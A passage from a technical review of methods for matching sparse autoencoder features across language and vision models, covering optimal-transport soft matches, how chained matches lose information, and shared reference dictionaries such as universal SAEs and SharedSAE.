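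Their Tree SAE assigns parents during training. Features are arranged in layers, and each feature either has one parent in an earlier layer or starts a new tree. A child can fire only if its parent does, so containment within one dictionary is exact and transitive, however rare the child is. The training loss again measures how well each level, combined with the levels before it, reconstructs the input, which pushes parents towards directions their children share. The method periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs are still poorly reconstructed.

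Cao and colleagues compared SAE designs with about 24,000 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The Tree SAE performed about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, and both did better than a TopK SAE. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than either, so its explicit tree didn't worsen reconstruction as Matryoshka's design did. However, it left more dead features than the other designs, and some of its parent-child pairs still failed the direction test. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which is close to the clean splits in the worked examples.

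The main benefit for chains would be that fewer links have to join a parent to a child. If every dictionary keeps a general base64 feature as well as features for letters and digits, each feature can match its own equivalent, and composing two "equal" links gives another "equal" link. The tree could also narrow the search, since a child's partner should usually be under its parent's partner. The published comparisons measure the quality of single dictionaries, though, so it is unclear how well trees from different training runs would agree. A tree also allows only one parent per feature, so "blue square" would have to go under either "blue" or "square", and its parent might differ between training runs.

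## Composing soft matches

A soft match is a table of weights, with a row for each feature in dictionary A and a column for each feature in dictionary B. Each weight is how much of the row's feature corresponds to the column's feature. For example, half of "blue square" can be assigned to "blue" and half to "square". We can compose two such tables by arithmetic, without deciding at each step which matches to keep.

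### Transport plans and row fractions

One version of the table is a transport plan, in which every feature on both sides has a weight set in advance. Row $i$ adds up to $a_i$, the weight of feature $i$ in A, and column $j$ adds up to $b_j$, the weight of feature $j$ in B. The weights in each dictionary add up to 1. The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. Khosla and Williams picture the features of one network as warehouses that send material and those of the other as warehouses that receive it. A sender can split its stock among several receivers, but it must send all of it, and each receiver must get exactly the amount set for it. The cost of a shipment depends on how different the two features are, and the best plan has the lowest total cost.

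The other version divides each row of a plan by its total. This gives the row fractions $T_{ij} = p_{ij}/a_i$, where $T_{ij}$ is the fraction of feature $i$ that corresponds to feature $j$. Each row adds up to 1, but column sums are not fixed.

Fractions compose by matrix multiplication:

$$T^{AC}_{ik} = \sum_j T^{AB}_{ij}\,T^{BC}_{jk}.$$

For a plan $p$ from A to B and a plan $q$ from B to C, the composed plan is

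$$s_{ik} = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij}\,q_{jk}}{b_j}.$$

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) writes the same formula in matrix form as $P\,\mathrm{diag}(1/b)\,Q$. Dividing $s_{ik}$ by $a_i$ gives the formula for fractions.

The formula for plans works only if both plans give each feature of B the same weight. *Theoretical Guarantees for Bridging Metric Measure Embedding and Optimal Transport* (2020) states this condition in its general form. Suppose a feature of B has weight 0.02 in the first plan, computed on web pages, and 0.05 in the second, computed on source code. Whichever number we divide by, the composed table will generally have the right totals at only one end. Multiplying the fractions still gives rows that add up to 1, but it mixes correspondences that hold for different kinds of text, and these can differ a lot. When Suvorikova and colleagues computed the same plans on stories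 about animals and on stories about families, 91 of the 120 fractions they tested differed significantly. All the links in a chain should therefore be computed on the same inputs.

If a feature of B has zero weight, as a dead feature does, the formula would divide by zero. *Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao Reconstruction of Discrete space Population Dynamics* (2026) sets that feature's contribution to zero, which is harmless because no weight passes through it.

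### Soft matches for base64

Suppose that in the base64 example, letters carry 0.6 of the parent's weight, digits 0.3 and encoded ASCII text 0.1. In a chain from a small dictionary to a large one and then to another small one, the parent's weight splits among the three children and then sums back to $0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1$, so the composed match is complete and correct.

From a large dictionary through a small one to another large one, every child first goes entirely to the parent. The parent's weight then divides in the same proportions whichever child it came from. The composed plan is

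| From the first large dictionary | To letters | To digits | To ASCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Digits | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| ASCII | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The correct entries are on the diagonal and add up to 0.46, which is the probability of reaching the right child if we pick a bit of weight at random in the first dictionary and follow it. The probability is 0.6 for letters but only 0.1 for ASCII.

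These numbers depend on the formula's assumption that weight mixes evenly inside each middle feature. But the two links are equally compatible with a table that returns every child to itself, or with one that returns only 0.2 of the weight to the right child. Even mixing is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but only a direct comparison of the two large dictionaries can show which table is right.

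Suvorikova and colleagues prove that composition is exact when each dictionary in the chain is finer than the last, for clean splits and a cost based on activation similarity. If letters make up 0.6 of the parent and capitals make up half of letters, the chain assigns $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ of the parent to capitals, and so does the direct plan. A cosine threshold can fail on such a chain. The proof doesn't cover chains that go back from a coarse dictionary to a fine one.

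Absorption is also visible in the composed table. Suppose dictionaries A and C each have separate features for "starts with S" and "short", while in B the "short" feature has absorbed the S direction. Suppose also that "short" is one of 100 equally common S words and that both concepts are equally strong. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of absorption, the best plan sends 99% of A's "starts with S" feature to B's "starts with S" feature and 1% to the absorbing feature. It also sends all of A's "short" feature to the absorbing feature, which therefore gets half its weight from each of the two A features. The reverse plan from B to C splits the absorbing feature's weight in the same proportions, so the composition sends half of A's "short" to C's "short" and half to C's "starts with S".

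About 99% of the weight in this example still reaches the right feature because "short" carries so little of it, so a single score for the whole chain would hide the error. The example also matches these features only among themselves, whereas in a full dictionary other features compete for the same weight.

### How chains blur

Mutual information measures how much we learn about the feature at one end of a soft match by knowing the feature at the other. If two dictionaries each represent 100 equally weighted concepts, all split like base64 into children with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a perfect direct match between them carries 7.94 bits. A chain through a third dictionary with one feature per concept carries 6.64 bits, enough to identify the concept but not the child.

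A composed match can never carry more information than either of its links. This follows from the data processing inequality. *Quantitative Stability of Regularized Optimal Transport and Convergence of Sinkhorn's Algorithm* (2021) gives the form needed here, that passing two distributions through the same table of fractions cannot make them easier to tell apart. Each feature of A has its own distribution over the features of B, and the second link can make these distributions more alike but not less. The composed match therefore carries no more information than the first link, and reading the chain backwards gives the same limit for the second.

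Long chains therefore tend to spread a feature's weight more evenly across its possible matches. Suppose every dictionary has the same two sibling features, and each link assigns 90% of a feature's weight to its counterpart and 10% to the counterpart's sibling.

| Links in the chain | Share that reaches the right feature | Information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
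| 5 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

After ten links, the composed match is close to a coin toss. Taking the top partner at each step would lead to the right feature every time, but it would hide how much the evidence had weakened. In the base64 chain, the same method causes errors because it matches digits and ASCII to letters with the same apparent certainty as it matches letters to letters. Keeping the full table until the end of the chain at least shows how uncertain the result is.

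Composing soft matches can also understate how well the first and last dictionaries match. If all the dictionaries are noisy copies of one another, a direct comparison of the first and last might still give 90%. A low composed weight is therefore a reason to compare those two directly, and shouldn't count as evidence that they differ.

Part of the blur comes from how researchers compute plans. Exact methods are slow for large dictionaries, with a running time that grows at least as fast as $d^3 \log d$ for $d$ features. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) showed that favouring spread-out plans makes the problem much faster to solve. This preference also makes the result less sensitive to noise. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if no entry of the cost matrix changes by more than $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta/\varepsilon$ of the weight moves, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of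 the preference. But it also gives every feature in one dictionary at least a little weight on every feature in the other, whereas an exact solver can always find a best plan for two dictionaries of size $d$ with at most $2d-1$ non-zero entries.

To measure how much this matters, they computed plans between 64-feature SAEs trained with different seeds on a small model of children's stories, and compared each SAE with itself.

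| Strength $\varepsilon$ | Average share on the top partner, different seeds | Effective number of partners, different seeds | Share on the same feature, SAE compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.674 | 2.7 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.515 | 5.7 | 0.998 |
| 0.30 | 0.242 | 24.0 | 0.688 |
| 0.60 | 0.134 | 39.3 | 0.208 |

The effective number of partners counts equal partners fully and minor ones less. At a strength of 0.10, the top partner holds only about half of a feature's weight, so following only the top partners discards the other half at every step. Comparing an SAE with itself gives an almost perfect match at that setting, which suggests that most of the spread reflects real differences between the SAEs.

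The same setting is too strong for some larger models. When an SAE trained on Pythia-160M is compared with itself, only 28% to 29% of the weight stays on the right features. Composing that plan with itself would leave at most 29% there, and possibly as little as 8%. Running this self-comparison before composing regularised plans is useful because the blur it reveals builds up along the chain.

*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) measures how much worse predictions become when each layer keeps only its top partner. Shah and Khosla used soft matches to predict the activations of each layer in one language model from a weighted mix of layers in another. Between the one-billion and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.558 with the real activations.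 Keeping only the top-weighted layer lowered this to 0.502, and scores fell for all six pairs of models tested.

Not all of that loss comes from discarding correct matches. When Shah and Khosla shuffled the sets of weights among the layers, the mix still beat the single top layer in five of the six pairs, and in three of those it kept more than half of the gain. Averaging several predictions seems to help even when the weights belong to the wrong layers.

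### The soft matching distance

The total cost of the best plan also gives a distance between two whole networks. Khosla and Williams describe each feature by its vector of activations over a fixed set of inputs. For network X with $n_X$ features and network Y with $n_Y$, they define

$$d(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert^2},$$

where every row of $P$ adds up to $1/n_X$ and every column to $1/n_Y$. If the networks have the same number of features, there is always a best plan that is a one-to-one assignment. With these equal weights, the match only has to become soft when the sizes differ.

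This soft matching distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Z is at most the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. The proof uses the composed plan. It is simplest when the cost $m$ of matching two features is itself a distance:

$$\text{direct cost} \;\le\; \sum_{i,k} m_{ik}\,s_{ik} \;\le\; \sum_{i,j,k} (m_{ij}+m_{jk})\,\frac{p_{ij}\,q_{jk}}{b_j} \;=\; \text{cost of } p + \text{cost of } q.$$

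The first step holds because the composed plan has the right totals. The direct comparison could therefore choose it, and the best plan available to that comparison cannot have a higher cost. The second step applies the triangle inequality to single features, and the last uses the condition that both plans give B the same weights. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) extends the argument to squared costs by taking square roots. Cuturi shows that the argument still works if we only allow plans whose mutual information is below some limit, because composing two such plans gives another plan below that limit.

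The proof requires the composed plan to be valid, not optimal, and it is seldom optimal. In the base64 example, suppose the two large dictionaries are identical and the cost is the squared distance between activation patterns of length 1. With the same weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance between each large dictionary and the small one is 0.82, so the triangle inequality limits the distance between the large ones to 1.65. This bound is uninformative because distances between non-negative activation patterns of length 1 can't exceed $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The composed plan gives a distance of 1.04, but the true distance is 0.

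When both links are short, the bound limits how much weight the composed plan can put on pairs of dissimilar features. If both links have a distance of 0.1, the composed plan has an average squared distance of at most $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Pairs with a cosine below 0.7 have a squared distance above 0.6, so they can hold at most $0.04/0.6$, or about 7%, of the weight. At least 93% of the composed match would therefore pass a direct comparison at the usual cutoff of 0.7, although the match could still confuse siblings that are this similar to each other.

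Real links may be much longer. For the small SAEs of Suvorikova and colleagues, the average squared distance between linked features from different seeds was about 0.7, before adding any preference for spread-out plans. That is a distance of about 0.84, and two links of that length again add up to more than the maximum.

There is good evidence that the soft matching distance captures something about individual features. Khosla and Williams gradually rotated the activations of one image classifier and compared it with another trained from a different seed. The score based on their matching fell as the rotation increased, so the networks' individual neurons resemble each other more than arbitrary directions in the same space do. A later paper, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), tested how well several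 scores separate 35 vision models by design and training method. For soft matching, the average similarity within a family was 3.59 standard deviations higher than between families. The best score, which compares how each model arranges its inputs, reached 3.95. Both studies support using the distance to summarize how similar two networks are, but neither checks whether individual matches still hold when chained across several networks.

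### Choosing the weights

Equal weights suit neurons in networks of the same size, but they represent splits well only if every feature splits into the same number of parts. If a large dictionary has four times as many features as a small one, a parent in the small dictionary has as much weight as four features in the large one. If the parent has three children, a quarter of its weight must go to unrelated features. If it has eight, half of the children's weight must come from unrelated features.

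Suvorikova and colleagues weight each feature by its energy, the average of its squared activation when its decoder direction has length 1. They divide by the dictionary's total energy so the weights add up to 1. In a clean split, the children's energies add up to the parent's, so the parent can match its children and nothing else. Only one plan is possible for that group, because each child can only receive its own energy from the parent.

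Firing frequency has the same property, since the children of a clean split never fire together. But it gives different shares when some children fire more strongly than others, which changes the composed match. The shares below are invented for the chain from one large dictionary through the parent to another large dictionary.

| Weights | Letters | Digits | ASCII | Average share that reaches the right child |
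|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Frequency | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |

The energy version is the worst of the three for ASCII. It looks best only because one child has most of the weight.

Unequal weights also explain why a match can look strong from one side and weak from the other. For the "mom" and "dad" features described earlier, the same entry of the plan was 98.75% of the first feature's weight but only 54.76% of the second's, because the second has 1.8 times as much energy. If we follow the plan from the first feature to the second and back, only about 54% of the weight returns to the first, which a study that recorded only the 98.75% would miss.

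Energy weighting has its own drawback, because a few features hold much of the energy. In GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 features, between 6 and 11 features accounted for half of it, and Suvorikova and colleagues note that such features often fire on punctuation and function words. An energy-weighted score for a chain would therefore mostly reflect features that few people want to label. Disagreement between seeds is concentrated in the low-energy features. Across three larger models, the features holding the last 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the matching cost between two seeds.

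The choice of weights can determine whether a difference appears. With energy weights, the small SAEs matched less well on family stories than on animal stories by about 15 standard errors, but with equal weights and the same costs, the difference was about one standard error. For carrying labels along a chain, it seems best to compute the plan with energy or frequency weights but report its accuracy feature by feature.

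Suvorikova and colleagues measured ten plans between five SAEs but didn't compose any of them. These plans would be enough to compare composed plans with direct ones, though only for dictionaries of equal size.

### Letting features stay unmatched

A transport plan has to place all of a feature's weight, even when the feature has no counterpart. Suppose base64 features hold 3% of the energy in dictionary A but only 2% in B. At least a third of A's base64 weight must then go to unrelated features. Suvorikova and colleagues prove more generally that the weight crossing between unrelated groups is at least half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' totals. If B has no features for a concept, all of that concept's weight has to cross. In a chain of matches, the next link carries this misplaced weight further.

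One remedy is to drop the requirement that the weights on one side add up to fixed totals. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses such a score, called semi-matching, which is the same as the best-partner rule. Some units in the larger network can then stay unmatched, but every feature of the first network must still be matched, and the composed result is no longer a transport plan.

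Unbalanced transport instead lets weight on either side stay unmatched, with a penalty. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per unit on each side, leaving two features unmatched adds a penalty of $2\lambda$ per unit, so matching them is worthwhile only if their distance is less than $2\lambda$. For decoder directions of length 1, a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to a distance of 0.775, so setting $\lambda$ to about 0.387 reproduces the usual cutoff. The "make sure" feature had a cosine of 0.35 with the closest feature in the smaller dictionary, which corresponds to a distance of 1.14, so it would stay unmatched.

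The resulting distance can still obey the triangle inequality. *Fast Unbalanced Optimal Transport on a Tree* (2020) proves this when the penalty for matching two features is itself a distance and the penalties for discarding weight don't differ too much between features. If they do, moving weight to a feature with a low discard penalty and discarding it there could give a lower total penalty than discarding it where it started. Using the same discard penalty for all features always meets the second condition.

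Composing the plans themselves takes more care. If 80% of a middle feature has a match in A and 80% has a match in C, the usual formula connects 64% of it from A to C. The real overlap could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on whether the same part is matched on both sides. Over a chain of six such links, the formula would leave only 26% connected. Partial plans therefore tend to replace wrong matches with missed ones.

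A common way to compute partial plans is to add a dummy feature to each dictionary, which takes all the unmatched weight. When we compose the plans, weight that reaches a dummy has to stay unmatched for the rest of the chain. If we treated the dummy as an ordinary middle feature, a feature of A with no partner in B would go to the dummy and from there to features of C that also have no partner in B, so the chain would match features only because both are absent from B.

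Another approach penalises departures from the totals instead of forbidding them. Suvorikova and colleagues show that their stability result extends to such plans, although their experiments use fixed totals. When the totals can vary, the two plans in a chain may give the same middle feature different weights, which breaks the condition for composing them. *Optimal Entropy-Transport problems and a new Hellinger-Kantorovich distance between positive measures* (2015) solves this problem for one such distance by rescaling the plans in a larger space until they agree on the middle, and proves that the triangle inequality holds. The distances can therefore be chained safely, although the matches remain as uncertain as before.

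### Transport between layers

Optimal transport can also measure how similar two features are before they are matched. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use it to match features in different layers of a language model, where decoder directions are hard to compare. They describe each feature by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires. Each token is represented by the model's activation vector for that token at the layer of the feature being matched, so a feature becomes a cloud of weighted points. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other.

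This method uses transport to compare the tokens of two features but then gives each feature its single nearest partner, so it doesn't produce a soft match. Cao, Do and Thai prove that sampling noise can't change the chosen partner if the gap between the nearest and second-nearest candidates exceeds twice the largest error in the distances. A small gap is therefore a useful warning, and sibling features could easily produce one. But a large enough gap at every link only shows that each match is stable, and a stable match to a parent feature still loses the child.

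Their experiments include two older methods, decoder cosine and the method of Balagansky and colleagues, each in direct and composed form. For 100 features in each setting, a language model judged whether the descriptions of matched features were similar. The table gives the percentage of matches that it judged similar.

| Model and layers | Decoder cosine, direct | Decoder cosine, composed | Balagansky, direct | Balagansky, composed | Token clouds, direct |
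|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 33.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 34.8 |

Composed matches did worse than direct matches in seven of the eight comparisons. This agrees with the earlier finding by Balagansky and colleagues and extends it to a second model and a second matching method. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because there was no random-pairing baseline, and some of the composed scores may be close to chance. Direct matching also did poorly in Gemma, so composition could not lower the scores much further.

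The token-cloud method had the highest score in every row, by a wide margin in Gemma, but the comparison doesn't include a composed version of it. Adding its distances along a chain of matches also wouldn't automatically give a bound on the distance between the first and last features. The points come from the layer of the feature being matched, so the distances for a link into layer 8 and a link into layer 11 are in different spaces, and the triangle inequality doesn't apply. It would apply if every link used the same space and a cost function that is a distance.

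## Replacing chains of matches with a shared reference

Chains of matches fail partly because matching methods fit each link separately. An alternative is to match every model to a shared reference set of features, and to count two features as a match when both match the same reference feature. For the 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, this would take 96 matchings instead of 4,560 pairwise ones, and no match would depend on a path through other SAEs.

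### Why loops cancel

Suppose that models A, B and C and the reference all have the same number of features, and that every match to the reference is one-to-one. Let $P_A$ be a table with a row for each feature of A and a column for each reference feature, with a 1 where the two match and a 0 elsewhere. The matches between A and B are then $P_A P_B^\top$, where $\top$ swaps rows and columns. Going from A to B to C gives

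$$P_A P_B^\top\; P_B P_C^\top = P_A P_C^\top.$$

The middle term, $P_B^\top P_B$, drops out because going from the reference to B and back returns every reference feature to itself. This leaves the direct match between A and C. By the same cancellation, following the matches around a loop of any length returns each feature to itself.

Matching through a shared reference guarantees that the matches are consistent, but not that they are correct. Matching feature 1 to feature 1, feature 2 to feature 2 and so on in every model would also close every loop, but those matches would mean nothing because the order of the features is arbitrary.

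If some matches to the reference are partial or many-to-one, the result depends on the same middle factor, $P_B^\top P_B$. Its $(i, j)$ entry counts the features of B that match both reference feature $i$ and reference feature $j$. The table follows from this algebra and contains no measurements.

| How B matches the reference | $P_B^\top P_B$ | Chain from A through B to C |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Identity | Same pairs as the direct match |
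| Some reference features have no partner in B | Zeros on the diagonal | Can miss pairs, adds none |
| Several features of B share a reference feature | Numbers above 1 on the diagonal | Same pairs as the direct match |
| One feature of B matches several reference features | Non-zero entries off the diagonal | Can add extra pairs |

The missed pairs are easy to recover. If A and C have a "make sure" feature but B doesn't, we can compare A and C through the reference instead of through B.

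Matching two features whenever they share a partner in the reference is transitive but coarse. If the reference has only one base64 feature, a feature for base64 letters in A and a feature for base64 digits in C both match it, so they match each other directly as well as through a chain.

Extra pairs appear when one feature of B matches several reference features, as a base64 parent does when the reference has only its children. We can prevent them by storing the full set of reference features that each feature covers and comparing whole sets, since set equality and containment are both transitive. But this requires a reference at least as fine-grained as every dictionary matched to it, and large SAE dictionaries don't seem to meet this requirement.

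### Neurons in a common space

Researchers who merge networks by averaging their weights have tested the one-to-one case. Averaging makes sense only if neuron 5 in one network does the same job as neuron 5 in the other, so the researchers first have to put the neurons in a common order. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with the next layer's incoming weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Crisostomi (2026) notes in *Model Merging* that a network with hidden layers of widths $d_1, \dots, d_L$ therefore has $d_1! \times \dots \times d_L!$ equivalent versions.

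Git Re-Basin, a standard method, finds a reordering of neurons for each pair of networks separately. In *C²M³*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) used it to reorder network A to match B, then C, then the original A. The final weights were at a distance of 41.07 from the original weights, and loops that began at B or C ended no closer to their starting points. The returned network still computes the same function as A, because only the order of its neurons has changed. But its neurons no longer line up with the original ones, so averaging the two networks would fail. Even with two networks, the match from A to B is not guaranteed to be the reverse of the match from B to A.

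C²M³ instead gives each network $p$ a reordering $P^p_i$ at every layer $i$ that connects it to a common space. If $W^p_i$ is the layer's weight matrix, the method maximises

$$\sum_{p\neq q}\sum_i \left\langle (P^p_i)^\top W^p_i P^p_{i-1},\; (P^q_i)^\top W^q_i P^q_{i-1}\right\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. In other words, it looks for the orders in which the weights of all the networks resemble each other most.

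Solving this exactly is impractical, so Crisostomi and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves the solution in steps. Each step computes how the total would change with each entry of each reordering, finds the one-to-one assignments that would most improve the total by this estimate, and moves the solution part of the way towards them. The algorithm stops when the total hardly changes. It updates all layers together, whereas Git Re-Basin updates them one at a time in random order, and the order can change the accuracy of a merged network by up to 10%.

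The round-trip distance falls to 0, as it must algebraically. The weights of five image classifiers also had a cosine similarity about three times as high in the common space as before mapping, which is better evidence that the matches are meaningful. The merged networks also worked better. The table shows the test accuracy after merging five networks trained from different starting weights. MergeMany, the older method for merging several networks, repeatedly aligns one network to the average of the others. Each figure is the better of two results, with and without a correction that restores the usual spread of activations after averaging.

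| Networks and data | MergeMany | C²M³ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, EMNIST | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

With only two networks, C²M³ did about as well as Git Re-Basin, so the gain with five probably comes from treating them together rather than from better pairwise matching. The comparison doesn't isolate cycle consistency, though, because the two methods also differ in how they optimise and where they average.

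Using one of the networks as the reference would also close every loop. When Crisostomi and colleagues tried this with five ResNets, accuracy depended heavily on which one they chose and fell to 65% for the worst choice. The common space did as well as the best choice. This is a reason to be cautious about using a single SAE as the reference.

C²M³ assumes that the networks have equal widths, since each reordering uses every neuron exactly once. It therefore cannot represent a neuron that has split or has no counterpart, and would assign partners even to the many AlexNet units for which Li, Yosinski and colleagues found no good match.

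### One dictionary for several models

SAEs can instead learn the reference and the matches to it at the same time. Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal SAEs for vision models in 2025. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use one numbered list of features, so feature 512 should be the same feature in every model. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model computes feature strengths for a batch of inputs. Each model's decoder is then trained to reconstruct that model's activations from those feature strengths.

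Giving features in different models the same number doesn't guarantee that they behave the same way. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained its own version of a universal SAE on four language models. When each model ran its own encoder, the median correlation between two models' activations of the same feature was 0. Activations agreed well only for the features the models used most.

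SharedSAE, their own design, produces much closer agreement. They trained it on models with one to two billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time. It works as follows:

1. Each model reads the same text with its own tokenizer, and the tokenizers may divide words differently. The method extends each model's stretch of tokens until all four stretches spell the same text, then takes each model's activation at the last token.
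2. Each model's encoder turns its activation into a list of feature strengths, $a_m$.
3. On about half of the training steps, the models choose the active features together. The method divides each list by its length, adds the lists up and keeps the 128 largest totals: $\mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m a_m/\lVert a_m\rVert\right)$. On the other steps, one model chosen at random picks the features for all four.
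4. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's activation from that model's strengths on the chosen features. Every feature therefore has a separate decoder direction in each model.
5. Each decoder also rebuilds its model's activation from each of the other models' strengths, rescaled to a suitable size.
6. Training reduces the errors from steps 4 and 5, plus a small term that revives features that have stopped firing.

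Step 3 divides by length because typical activation sizes differ a thousandfold between these models. An earlier version added up the raw strengths, and Gemma accounted for 93% of the total, so its activations effectively determined which features were selected for all the models.

When each model chose its features alone, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for a separate SAE per model. The median correlation between two models' activations of the same feature was 0.785, while for separate SAEs matched after training it was 0.428. This matching favors the separate SAEs, because each feature got its best partner even if another feature already had the same one. Matching two SAEs trained on the same model, Qwen3, with different seeds gave only 0.770.

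About 86% of SharedSAE's features had a typical correlation above the lineage cutoff of 0.5. A label carried from Qwen to Llama to OLMo therefore usually ends up on a feature that would also pass a direct comparison with the Qwen feature, and adding more models to the path doesn't weaken the match.

To test the labels, Ognev and colleagues described 90 features four times each, using a different model's strongest examples each time. All four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of them. The researchers had picked most of the candidates for broad use and high correlation, so this is a favourable sample.

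The features' effects on the models' output agreed less. Strengthening a feature made certain next tokens more likely, and the median overlap between two models' top 30 such tokens was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features. The overlap misses some agreement because features can promote the same meaning in different words or languages. Even so, a label that describes when a feature fires seems safer to carry over to another model than one that describes its effect on the output.

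### A shared space with one SAE

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, separate the two tasks that SharedSAE combines by first learning a common space of 3,072 dimensions and then training a single SAE on it. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and the path also includes two small networks that all the models share. Training rewards reconstructing a model's own activation, reconstructing another model's activation for the same text, and mapping different models' activations for the same text to nearby points in the space.

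The space was built from four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each and then frozen. OLMo 2 7B was added afterwards by training only its adapters. The SAE has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time, and its input did not identify which model an activation came from.

For the same text, the sets of features active in two different models had an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Chance would give about 0.001. At an overlap of 0.6, the two models share roughly 24 of the 32 features active in each. Pairs that included OLMo overlapped as much as the others, even though the SAE was not trained on OLMo's activations.

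These results apply only to compatible models. Kim and colleagues first fitted a linear map from each candidate model to a Llama model and tested whether the map could pick out the matching text among 4,096 texts. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and only the high scorers were kept. A shared reference may therefore work well for some groups of models and not at all for others.

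Even with a common space, translating from A to C through B can give a different result from translating directly. If $E$ is a model's map into the space and $D$ its map out, the direct translation is $D_C E_A$, and the one through B is $D_C E_B D_B E_A$. The two agree only if $E_B D_B$ changes nothing, which can't hold everywhere when B has fewer dimensions than the common space. SmolLM2, one of the four original models, has 2,048 dimensions. As with partial matches, it is better to translate directly through the common space than to pass through another model.

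### Mapping whole spaces

A third option is to fit a map from one model's whole activation space to another's and use it to transfer a dictionary. If $Q_{AB}$ is a linear map from A to B, a decoder direction $d$ in A becomes $Q_{AB}\,d$ in B and $Q_{BC}\,Q_{AB}\,d$ in C. No step requires choosing a partner, so a chain can't go to the wrong sibling. If the maps are rotations, they also preserve every angle, so the angle between "letters" and "digits" is the same in C as in A.

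The best evidence about composing such maps comes from models that represent images and text in one space. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) fitted rotations between several such models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA, after subtracting each model's average vector. A rotation fitted only on images raised the average cosine between two models' vectors for the same image from near 0 to about 0.8–0.9. It also brought the models' text vectors much closer together. More flexible maps matched the images better but transferred poorly to text.

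They then compared $Q_{BC}\,Q_{AB}$ with a map fitted directly from A to C. On three image collections, the composed map did almost as well, and in some cases better. The cosine bound doesn't guarantee this, since two links at 0.85 allow an end-to-end cosine as low as 0.445. If errors accumulated as independent drift, it would be about 0.72. We would expect the composed map to nearly equal the direct one if the models are noisy copies of one common geometry.

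The round-trip test is weaker. A rotation fitted from B to A on the same data is automatically the inverse of the one from A to B, so Gupta and colleagues fitted the two on separate random samples, each with 95% of the training pairs. The round trip barely changed classification accuracy, but any two such samples share at least 90% of all the pairs. Classification is also a coarse test, because a map that keeps dog breeds apart could still blur two closely related features. The study didn't involve SAE features either.

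The size of the middle model also limits what a chain can preserve. A linear chain from 768 dimensions through 512 and back to 768 can preserve at most 512 dimensions, however good each map is.

In 2025, Chen, Merullo and colleagues used model stitching to transfer SAE features from one language model to another. Stitching joins two networks with a learned map between their activation spaces. Ognev and colleagues tested a related method on a frozen shared dictionary. They mapped a new model's activations linearly into Qwen3's space, used Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and mapped the result back. The alternative was to train a new encoder and decoder for the model while leaving the dictionary unchanged.

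| New model | How it joined | Median correlation with the original models | Variance explained, relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Linear map | 0.722 | 69.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | New encoder and decoder | 0.785 | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Linear map | 0.757 | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | New encoder and decoder | 0.784 | 97.2% |

The correlations for the linear map exclude Qwen3, whose inclusion would inflate them. With a linear map, the features still fired in mostly the right places, but the reconstruction lost almost a third of the variance that a separate SAE could explain. A dictionary carried over to a new model may therefore be good enough for transferring labels but miss much of what that model represents.

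### Does joint training create the agreement?

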